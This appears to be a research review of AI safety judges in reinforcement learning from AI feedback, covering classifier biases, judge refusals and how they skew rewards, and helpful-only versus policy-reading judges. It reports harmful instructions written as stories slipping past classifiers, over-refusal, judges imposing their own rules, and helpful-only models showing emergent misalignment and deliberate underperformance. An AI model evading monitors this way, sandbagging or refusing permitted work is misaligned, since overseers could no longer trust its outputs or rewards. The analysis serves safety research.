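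Two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations and offers of other help, changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, roughly the same as for the control sentences. This is consistent with the training data being at fault, although the classifiers also differ in other ways. Feng and colleagues also reduced the average failure rate across seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a small share of their internal components. The classifiers that also label refusals could still recognise genuine refusals afterwards.

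Models also produce responses that mix caution with compliance without anyone adding sentences to them. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with two people who labelled 200 responses as refusals or not. ChatGPT-5 matched the people closely, with a correlation of 0.98, but smaller open models did worse. Typical errors involved responses that started with a warning and then gave substantive guidance. The labelled set covers only ten prompts, so it is better evidence of what kind of mistake judges make than of how often they make it.

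A developer can try to prevent this mistake in the judge's instructions. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, instructs a judge to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer, not a refusal. Such an instruction may not be enough, since GPT-4o failed to follow a similar one about empty promises in *HarmMetric Eval*.

The tone of the whole response can matter as well. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in different styles. People's labels hardly changed. But when the responses read like stories, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harm, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Each of the 50 harmful responses counts for 2 percentage points, so the large change for HarmBench's classifier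 is more convincing than the small ones. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

### Responses from the judge's own family

A judge may also favour models from its own family. This is hard to measure, because a strong family wins often with every judge, so its own judge can look biased when it isn't. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how each family's responses did with its own judge and with judges from three other families. On general prompts, all four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 and up to 8.4 points for Gemma 2.

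Familiarity may explain much of this bias. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token (a word or part of a word), and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

Other results on self-preference are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which used health questions, Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models, but Llama judges showed no strong preference for other Llama models.

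There is less evidence on whether judges favour their own model family when assessing harm. Agnihotri and colleagues report that SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some from their own families that ChatGPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. This isn't clear evidence of favouritism, because a judge that labels almost every response a refusal will misjudge every family. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests responses to child-safety risks, found no strong family preference except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini also agreed least with people.

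Family bias is probably a smaller problem in RLAIF than in rankings of models. Both responses in a training pair usually come from the same policy, so any bonus the judge gives to that policy's family raises both scores and cancels out. The bias could matter if a developer mixes responses from several models in the training pairs. A judge that scores predictable text higher could also pick the more conventional of two responses from one policy, but none of these studies tested that.

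### What reaches the trained policy

Researchers have seen policies pick up a judge's preferences in wording. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an image-description model hedged more after training on a judge's preferences. On one test, its uses of "appears to be" and similar phrases rose from 649 to 1,252. Some of that caution may have been justified, since the training was meant to stop the model from describing things that weren't there.

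OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality also tended to favour responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit spread to responses without the nerdy personality. This was harmless, but it shows that a small, consistent preference can persist into a released product and affect conversations it was never meant for. The stock reassurances in Bai and colleagues' overtrained policies may have a similar cause. None of these studies trained a policy with a judge known to favour apologies, so it is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, that such a judge would teach apologetic wording.

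The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares AI judges with users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' responses. Users chose refusals on ethical grounds in 8% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 31% and Llama 3 70B in 27%. The gap is partly because users called far more ties. Without ties, the win rates are about 14%, 38% and 32%. For refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, they are much closer, at 26%, 31% and 27%. The judges therefore seem to reward the ethical explanation in particular. However, users aren't a neutral standard, since someone who wants harmful help will dislike any refusal.

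In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained policies on a judge's labels and measured over-refusal directly. They labelled the same 443 pairs in two ways. In one, Llama 3.3 70B judged each response as a whole. In the other, it answered narrow questions, such as whether the response was a refusal, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict. The two methods disagreed on 93 pairs.

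| Training labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge's overall verdict | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The harmless prompts resembled unsafe requests. The judge's verdicts had no measurable effect on over-refusal, while the rules reduced it. The comparison may favour the rules, because Lyu and Rahmani used them to select the pairs. They also didn't test whether tone explains the disagreements, so the link between a judge's bias towards apologies and over-refusal remains unproven.

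The most worrying prediction is that a policy could learn to word harmful answers so that the judge passes them as safe. None of these studies has observed this, but the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured suggest how it could happen. Suppose HarmBench's classifier supplies the safety score, 1 or 0, in Yuan and colleagues' reward. The helpfulness scores are the same as in the earlier example: 0.2 for a bare refusal, 0.7 for a careful answer and 0.9 for harmful instructions. In Eiras and colleagues' tests, the classifier passed 78% of safe responses, 12% of harmful ones in their original style and 36% of harmful ones written as stories.

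| Response | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Careful general answer | 0.55 |
| Harmful instructions, written as a story | 0.32 |
| Bare refusal | 0.16 |
| Harmful instructions, original style | 0.11 |

Harmful instructions receive less reward than a refusal when written in the original style, but twice as much when written as a story. The careful answer still receives the most, so the danger is greatest on prompts where the policy rarely writes one. The policy would also have to produce some harmful stories by chance before training could reinforce them.

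## What happens when the judge refuses to judge

A judge can also fail by giving no verdict, and this is most likely on the harmful text it is there to assess. Training continues, so the developer's code has to handle the unjudged response somehow, and how it does so affects the reward.

### Why safety training gets in the way

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A grading prompt contains such a request, often with a full answer attached. A model that has learned to react to such text may refuse the whole prompt, even though the grading task itself isn't a harmful request.

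*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusing a harmful task from refusing a harmless task because the supplied material is harmful. The researchers gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each with nine harmless tasks such as translation and summarizing. On average, Llama 3 produced harmful output on 0.2 of the nine tasks per text, and Qwen3 on 3.9. Because these figures count harmful outputs rather than refusals, they only roughly indicate which models would refuse to grade.

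Chu and colleagues want models to refuse more often in this situation, as a professional translator might decline to translate instructions for making a weapon. A model that met their standard would probably be a poor judge of harm.

Some developers address refusals in the judge's prompt. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a typical wording: "You are only classifying existing text." This may make the model less likely to refuse, but it can't change a filter that runs outside the model.

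### Four ways to lose a verdict

- In a written refusal, the judge replies with something like "I can't help with this" instead of a label.
- In a provider stop, a filter run by the company that hosts the judge blocks the answer.
- In an unparseable answer, the judge writes something, but the developer's script can't find a verdict in it.
- In a substituted policy, the judge gives a well-formed verdict based on its own idea of harm, not the developer's rules.

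Provider stops are easy to miss because each company reports them differently. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 judges give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. The codes they list are "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A script that recognizes only one company's code would report no refusals from the others.

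Checking for empty answers also misses some refusals. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), 87% of the refused responses on one medical test were empty, but the rest contained substantial clinical reasoning that the filter had blocked. On a test of rare diseases, Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions, while three other models refused none. Providers can also cut off access. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries for judgement often led to account suspensions.

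A judge's failure can also look like the behaviour of the model under test. *RefusalBench* (2026) used a panel of judges to measure how often models refuse biology questions. One judge labelled 58% of the responses in a follow-up test "non-responsive", but when the researchers read them, they found long technical answers. The study's main definition of refusal included that label, so the researchers had to remove it from the definition for this test.

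The hardest failure to detect is when a judge substitutes its own policy for the one it was given, because it still returns a verdict. Alloula and colleagues' judges, for example, mostly kept their verdicts when the definition of "unsafe" changed. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety-trained models are poorly suited to RLAIF because their fixed alignment prevents them from adapting to new policies. Researchers at Caltech describe a similar problem, "decision stickiness", in models that label text. When the models were confidently wrong, better instructions rarely changed their answers.

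The judge's standard can be stricter or looser than the developer's. The University of Pennsylvania's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people." *A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) raises the possibility that guardrails instead push a model's labels towards neutral.

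### What a forced choice hides

Bai and colleagues' comparison method can't show a refusal, because the script reads only the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)". Lee and colleagues also store just two probabilities for each pair, so they have nowhere to record a refusal.

Suppose a judge has a 0.95 probability of beginning a refusal, 0.03 of answering A, and 0.01 of answering B. Normalizing the probabilities of A and B gives a soft label of 0.75 for A. A judge that rarely refuses, and gives 0.72 to A and 0.24 to B, would produce the same label, so the preference model would learn the same thing from both.

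A judge model that tends to refuse can still label responses correctly, since it may recognize the worse response even if it is unlikely to discuss it. But the training that makes it likely to refuse may also bias its choice between A and B, for example towards whichever response sounds more like a refusal, and forcing it to choose would not remove that bias. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly, though GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for apologetic copies shows that such a bias is possible.

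Developers can look for hidden refusals by recording the combined probability of A and B before normalizing. This total is 0.04 for the reluctant judge and 0.96 for the willing one. A low total can also come from formatting, such as a line break before the answer, but that should affect all topics about equally. A total that is low only for violent or sexual material would suggest refusal.

Step-by-step reasoning can also hide a refusal. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) uses a two-step harmlessness prompt in which the judge first discusses both responses in writing, then reads that discussion and chooses one of the responses. If the judge refuses in the first step, it reads its own refusal as the discussion in the second. It may still choose a response, and the data would then contain a label that looks normal but is not based on any assessment.

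### Two documented cases

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, came across judge refusals while testing a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Claude was scoring responses from 1 to 10 on a benchmark with six safety questions. It refused to score two of the questions for all six models tested, whatever the models had written. The provider returned each refusal as an ordinary successful reply, so the script averaged the other four scores without warning. The team then found the same gap in all eight of its earlier reports that used the benchmark.

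The missing scores could have changed the result. The team's model averaged 9.00 on the four scored questions, and its strongest competitor averaged 9.75. Depending on the two missing scores, the team's model could have averaged between 6.3 and 9.3 over all six questions, and the competitor between 6.8 and 9.8. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that four questions were too few to separate the models.

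In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) measured judge refusals while choosing a judge for a safety test in ten African languages. The table shows the share of judgements that still failed or were blocked after up to three retries.

| Judge | Safe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, African languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
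| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 10.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable 5 failed so often that the team stopped its run early to save money. Gemini failed seven times as often on unsafe prompts in African languages as on those in English, so a developer who tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem.

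The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge that always answers can still be wrong, so people also reviewed samples of its labels in three languages. The reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of the labels, depending on the language and label type.

### How common refusals may be in training

Both cases concern evaluation, and neither team trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. None of the studies discussed here reports how often a judge refuses while labelling data for RLAIF, so any figure for that rate is a guess based on similar tasks.

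The closest evidence comes from a comparison task in *JudgeSense*, in which judges chose the more relevant of two passages from a collection of Covid research. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other 23 judges never refused. The passages were not harmful, so the topic alone seems to have triggered the refusals.

In other studies, models sometimes refused to rewrite, translate or summarize disturbing text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of requests to remove the hate from hateful English posts, depending on the model and the dataset. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries of criminal-court material.

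A judge that only has to choose a letter may refuse less often than a model that has to reproduce the text, but red-team prompts may trigger more refusals than court documents do. Refusal rates anywhere from near zero to a third or more seem plausible, so a developer would have to measure the rate for their own judge and data.

### Dropping pairs or calling them ties

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses to label, and 100 of them are severe, meaning that one response contains seriously dangerous material. The judge refuses to label 40% of the severe pairs and 1% of the rest. That makes 40 + 9 = 49 refusals, which is only about 5% of the data, but about four in five of those refusals are on severe pairs.

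If the developer drops the refused pairs, 60 of the remaining 951 are severe, so the severe share falls from 10% to 6.3%. The preference model then has fewer training examples of the cases where mistakes matter most. Labelling more pairs from the same source adds severe examples but doesn't restore their share.

Giving each remaining severe pair 1.65 times the weight of an ordinary one would bring the share back to 10%. This works if the refused pairs resemble the ones the judge labelled. If the judge refuses every pair on some topic, as Claude refused two whole questions in the Manacá study, there are no similar pairs left to weight.

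Researchers often drop refusals from their data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models edit social media posts, some of them hateful, and removed the refusals to avoid biasing the results. But removing them can also introduce bias, because the posts that trigger refusals aren't a random sample.

Scoring the refused pairs as ties can do more damage than dropping them. Suppose the judge gives the safer response a soft label of 0.9 whenever it answers, and the refused severe pairs resemble the others. Dropping the refused pairs leaves the score gap that the preference model learns at 2.2. Adding them as ties at 0.5 lowers the average label to 0.74 and the learned gap to about 1.0. If the refusals all concern one topic, scoring them as ties trains the preference model to treat dangerous and safe responses on that topic as equally good.

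### Counting a refusal as safe or harmful

When the judge scores one response at a time, the developer can also count a response with no verdict as safe or as harmful. Suppose the reward is again Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness times safety, and the helpfulness scores are still 0.7 for a careful answer, 0.2 for a bare refusal and 0.9 for harmful instructions. Suppose also that the judge refuses to score 40% of responses to severe prompts, regardless of their content, and is always right about the rest. The table shows the average rewards.

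| Treatment of a missing verdict | Careful answer | Bare refusal | Harmful instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the response | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Count as harmful (safety 0) | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Count as safe (safety 1) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Count as halfway (safety 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

If missing verdicts count as safe, harmful instructions get more reward than a bare refusal, and with the halfway score they still get slightly more. The careful answer gets the most reward in every row, but the policy may rarely write one in response to severe prompts.

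A developer can accidentally count refusals as safe, for example by using a script that searches for the word "harmful" and passes everything else. This hardly matters when refusals are rare. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), which examines how well automatic measures detect bias, one judge gave one unparseable answer in each of two datasets, and the study counted both as unflagged. The same rule would matter a great deal if 40% of the verdicts on severe prompts were missing.

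Counting missing verdicts as harmful keeps the three responses in the right order, but it weakens the reward signal. If the judge refuses to judge any of the responses to a prompt, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing about which was better.

A judge is probably more likely to refuse to score a response that discusses dangerous material in detail than one that simply declines. Counting the judge's refusals as harmful verdicts would then penalize careful answers. If the judge always scores bare refusals but fails to score more than about 71% of careful answers, the bare refusal earns more reward, and the policy learns to over-refuse. The effect could also differ by language. In AfriGuard, Claude Fable 5 failed to judge 10.8% of the responses to safe prompts in African languages and 3.4% in English, so counting those failures as harmful would teach the policy more caution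 in African languages.

Counting refusals as safe would be worse, because harmful instructions that always made the judge refuse would receive the full 0.9. Training would then favour responses that look harmful enough to make the judge refuse. None of these studies reports a policy learning to trigger refusals.

### Retrying and using another judge

Retrying helps when refusals are partly random. If the judge had an independent 40% chance of refusing on each attempt, three retries would leave 2.6% of the severe pairs without a verdict. But many refusals recur. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of answers about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused three, and both refused again when the researchers repeated the request.

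Rewording the instruction may work better, since Bellibatlu and colleagues note that this can change whether a judge answers. But the developer would then be using a different prompt for the most sensitive pairs than for the rest, which could affect the verdicts.

Developers can also send refused cases to a second judge. The two Claude models in *HealthBench-Psych* refused entirely different conversations, which suggests that even a closely related model may answer. But judges differ in strictness. The average score in the study was 0.524, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the average of the three judges, while Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. If the second judge is more lenient, severe cases will be scored more leniently than the rest. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a judge that engages with harmful text, such as the helpful-only model that Mu and colleagues used.

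### What to record

Menezes and colleagues recommend recording the judge's refusals for each item as well as the average score. This record would have exposed the two unscored questions immediately. It also shows whether refusals depend on the prompt or on the response, which determines what each default would reward.

Bellibatlu and colleagues store verdicts, provider refusals and unparseable answers separately, and keep the provider's original code. A developer who combines refusals with unparseable answers might spend time fixing the answer format when the real problem is a filter. The researchers also count the cases in which a judge answers under one wording and refuses under another.

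An overall refusal rate can hide much higher rates on some kinds of pairs. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the judge refused 5% of all pairs but 40% of the severe ones. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, found similarly large differences in refusal rates between subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 71% of the coding items and 3% of the games. Developers who train in several languages also need a separate rate for each language.

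The record should also include the exact version of the judge, because refusal rates can change sharply between versions. In *GlobeBench*, the rate fell from 80% for Claude Fable 5 to 41% for Fable 5.1, and from 64% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5. These models were answering rather than judging, but an update could change a judge's refusals in the same way. The record should show when a different model supplied the verdict. In one experiment in *REACT* (2026), a study of how to steer a model's reasoning, a fallback judge supplied 595 of 6,300 scores, and the paper reports which model it was.

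Without knowing the judge's version, a developer might not be able to explain a change in the training data. If an update cut the judge's refusal rate on severe pairs from 40% to 20%, and the developer continued to drop the pairs it refused, severe pairs would rise from 6.3% to 8.2% of the training data, even though the prompts and the policy hadn't changed.

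## Judges built to engage with harmful text

The most direct way to avoid judge refusals is to use a model that has not been trained to refuse. One option is a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. Another is a helpful-only model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

### Why developers first chose them

Bai and colleagues used both kinds, choosing the helpful-only model for its better written reasoning. They don't mention refusals as a reason.

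A helpful-only model had also criticized harmful answers in the earlier stage of the method. Its criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, so a judge that is willing to discuss harmful text may still describe it badly. With large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a rewrite made no noticeable difference to harmlessness.

Mu and colleagues chose their judge for its accuracy on harm. They report that a helpful-only model labelled disallowed content with higher precision, and that the choice of judge mattered a great deal, but they give no figures for the alternatives. The reported advantage is therefore fewer false alarms, not fewer missing verdicts. Refusal training may explain the difference by leading a judge to treat any sensitive subject as a violation, but the paper doesn't test this.

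### Can a safety-trained judge apply someone else's policy?

Ko and colleagues make the fullest case for helpful-only judges. They argue that a safety-trained model has already learned one policy and will keep applying it when a developer supplies another. In their example, the developer's policy says that information about dangerous substances is harmless if it is probably available on the web. A user asks which chemicals bombs contain, and the response names some common explosives. A safety-trained model still labels the response harmful, while a helpful-only model follows the policy and labels the response harmless.

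A mistake like this changes what the trained model learns. Suppose the reward is helpfulness times safety, and the chemical list scores 0.7 for helpfulness while a bare refusal scores 0.2. Under the developer's rules, the list should earn 0.7. If the judge applies its own rules and gives the list a safety score of 0, the list earns 0 and the refusal earns 0.2, so training favors the refusal.

The altered-definition tests by Alloula and colleagues support the argument, since the judges made at most about a third of the changes the new definitions required. Some judges did poorly even with the policy that banned only ball sports. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the material that was harmful by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. Two guard classifiers also did poorly.

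*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found judges much more responsive. Four small models judged records of what AI agents had done, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Switching policies changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A lenient policy would probably change fewer verdicts on ordinary material, because half of the cases the team sampled from its main benchmark were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the whole benchmark.

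Weng and colleagues changed the threshold for a violation, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations", while Alloula and colleagues reversed whether whole topics counted as harmful, such as by making every mention of self-harm safe. Both results make sense if safety-trained judges can be stricter or more lenient about harms they already recognize, but don't readily apply a policy that contradicts their own view of what is harmful. In that case, Ko and colleagues' argument applies mainly to developers with unusual policies.

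Responsive judges can also be too sensitive to how the policy is worded. Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts on top of those that changed when they reran the same prompt. For three of the four judges, the most disruptive rewrite moved the exceptions into a separate section at the front. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge, the rewrites flipped no more verdicts than rerunning the prompt did.

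### What the HELP benchmark measures

Ko and colleagues say that a helpful-only model needs general capability, a low refusal rate, and the ability to evaluate responses fairly under different safety policies. They tested the first two with existing benchmarks and built a new one, HELP, to test the third.

HELP contains 196 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In every pair, people rated the unsafe response more helpful than the safe one. The judge gets a point for choosing the unsafe response, so guessing would score about 50%.

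The team took public data, removed examples that teach refusal, and added comparisons in which a refusal is the worse response. It then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data in the usual way.

| Model | Refusal rate | HELP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional model | 53.0% | 30.1% |
| Conventional model, with its safety training attacked | 21.6% | 52.6% |
| Helpful-only model | 15.1% | 69.9% |
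| ShieldLM (guard classifier) | not tested | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard classifier) | not tested | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 19.4% |

The refusal rates come from four sets of harmful or harmful-sounding prompts, which the models answered as assistants, not judges. The paper's headline figures are relative changes. Its "29.25% higher accuracy" is a gain of 15.8 percentage points over Llama Guard 3, and its "30.28% reduction in refusal rate" is a drop of 6.5 points from the attacked model. With only 196 pairs, the helpful-only model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough that its lead over the other models is still convincing.

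The script allowed the conventional model to answer only "A" or "B", so refusals can't explain its score of 30.1%. It chose the safer response on about 70% of the pairs, although the other was more helpful. Forcing a safety-trained judge to answer therefore doesn't stop its training from influencing the answer.

HELP doesn't test whether a judge can detect harm. A judge that couldn't recognize harm at all could score 100% if it recognized helpfulness well. A judge that always picked the safer response would score 0%, although it would be ideal for producing harmlessness labels. GPT-4o's low score and the helpful-only model's high score are therefore possible even if GPT-4o detects harm very well and the helpful-only model detects it poorly. None of the three attributes covers harm detection, the most important ability for a judge whose job is to find harmful responses.

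The skill that HELP measures may not affect some rewards. If the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, an actually harmful response earns 0 however helpful the judge rates it. The skill matters when the developer permits something that the judge's training discouraged, as in the bomb example. Giving a helpful-only judge the altered definitions that Alloula and colleagues used would test this more directly.

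Ko and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.93 between refusal rate and HELP accuracy, so the models that refused least were generally the best at crediting harmful responses. The correlation comes from seven versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, most of which share training data, so it can't show that cutting refusals in a different model would have the same effect.

Results for one of the seven versions, the attacked model, suggest that a judge needs general ability as well as a low refusal rate. It refused 21.6% of prompts, compared with 28.8% for an intermediate version of the helpful-only model, but its HELP accuracy was lower, at 52.6% compared with 58.7%. The attack had also damaged its general ability, cutting its score on a maths test from 63% to 23%.

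Removing a model's refusals can also make it less likely to admit that it doesn't know something. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the helpful-only model declined to answer 2.4% of questions, compared with 20.0% for the conventional model. Both were right on less than 5% of the questions they attempted, so wrong answers rose from about 76% of all questions to 93%. A judge with the same habit would guess when it didn't understand a text, and its guesses would become labels in the training data.

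### The case against helpful-only judges

Training a model never to refuse can also cause emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2026, researchers found this in some of the five existing helpful-only models they tested, which included three versions of Claude. The worst was Jinx, based on the open model Qwen3 32B, which suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned responses much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better.

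Most of the five models also kept helping with harmful requests when explicitly instructed to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. This is worrying in a judge, which has to apply a written safety policy. But the researchers didn't test whether the models could label text correctly, and a model that answers a prohibited request might still label it as prohibited.

Other faults might carry over to judging more easily. Most of the models went along with users who expressed delusions, and a judge that agreeable could accept a response's claim to be harmless. The two models based on Qwen often defended the Chinese government on politically sensitive topics, even when they no longer refused to discuss them, so removing refusals evidently doesn't remove the original model's opinions. Attempts to remove refusals don't always succeed either, since the helpful-only version of Claude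 Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts.

A helpful-only judge is also a security risk because it will help anyone who gets access to it. The more information it can give about weapons or hacking, the more dangerous a leak would be. Bai and colleagues suspected that their helpful-only model helped more readily with dangerous tasks as training continued, and gave a question about making anthrax as an example.

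Outside researchers can rarely get a strong judge built to engage with harmful text. According to Ko and colleagues, developers who had used such models hadn't published their training data or methods. Outside researchers can modify a small open model, but small general-purpose models have judged harm poorly. In Gao's test, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model missed more than four in five harmful responses.

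### How strong the objections are

Much of the bad behaviour seems to depend on how developers train the model. The researchers who tested the five models also trained their own, and simple training against refusals reproduced many of the faults. Adding training on a written description of the character they wanted reduced most of these faults, including emergent misalignment and the failure to follow instructions to refuse. But the resulting models still often validated delusions, and some deliberately underperformed on arithmetic when doing well would have interfered with a goal.

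*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder case. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7% on a misalignment test because of a few narrow behaviours, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. A developer would want to check such a model's verdicts on self-harm before using them as rewards.

Mu and colleagues' helpful-only judge is the best evidence that a model can apply detailed safety rules without safety training. Its verdicts were accurate enough that training with them removed more than half of the policy's disallowed content. This result doesn't rule out subtler effects of the missing safety training on its judgement.

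The risk of a leak is harder to address. A developer can keep the judge on internal systems and let it output only a label, which limits misuse by people with access to those systems. These measures don't help if someone steals the model. Ko and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and say they intend such models as components for building safer ones, not as products. Large developers also use helpful-only models to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer that already has such a model would add less risk by using it as a judge than one that had to create it.

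### Judges that read a supplied policy

Guard classifiers avoid most refusals because their training teaches them to output labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the safety policy's boundaries from thousands of examples that people have labelled under that policy, because it is never given the policy itself. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining it.

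OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. The two models have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI based them on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it had trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. A developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

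OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the models several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label matches.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
| --- | --- |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

The extra training raised the larger model's score by about 14 points. On two public datasets that need only a single verdict, the safeguard models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%, within about 3 points of GPT-5's. One of those datasets consists of questions from users, so it gives only indirect evidence of how well the models judge a policy's responses.

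These models also offer a way to reduce refusals by judges without using a helpful-only model. When OpenAI tested them as chatbots, they still avoided producing disallowed content at least 95% of the time in every category of its standard test. In an independent test of policy reading, the larger one refused to judge only 0.5% of cases and the smaller one 4.0%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-5.5. A model can apparently learn to judge harmful text and still avoid writing it. However, the independent test covered topics such as fraud, privacy and sexual content, and refusals might be more common on weapons.

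### Long policies with exceptions

That test comes from *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 1,000 conversations has three policies of increasing difficulty, and the judge must name every rule the conversation breaks. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions; for example, a rule may apply only when the user mentions location data. The third expresses rules of this kind in invented terms, so the judge can't rely on familiar ideas of safety.

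The table shows how often the judge named exactly the right set of rules. Cases in which it refused don't count.

| Judge | What it reads | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
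| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An exact match is a strict standard. If errors on different rules were independent, a judge that was right on 94% of individual rules would get a full set of 16 right about 37% of the time. The reference labels also limit the scores, because they come from majority votes among large models, with experts checking samples. If 2% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match the full set about 72% of the time on the easiest policies.

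Those limits don't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the policy gained exceptions. It scored 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions listed beside that rule. Its main difficulty seems to be working out which parts of a long policy affect each other. This supports Mu and colleagues' preference for narrow questions, at least for smaller judges. Judging one rule at a time also made GPT-5.5 much more accurate on policies with exceptions, but slightly less accurate on the other two kinds of policy.

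Judges also misapplied simple rules by reacting to keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a prohibited claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot was quoting or denying it. A safety reward with this flaw would penalize responses that discuss harmful claims to reject them.

Zhang and colleagues ask judges for more than most rewards require, since a developer may want only a safe or unsafe verdict. But a judge that overlooks an exception can easily get that verdict wrong too.

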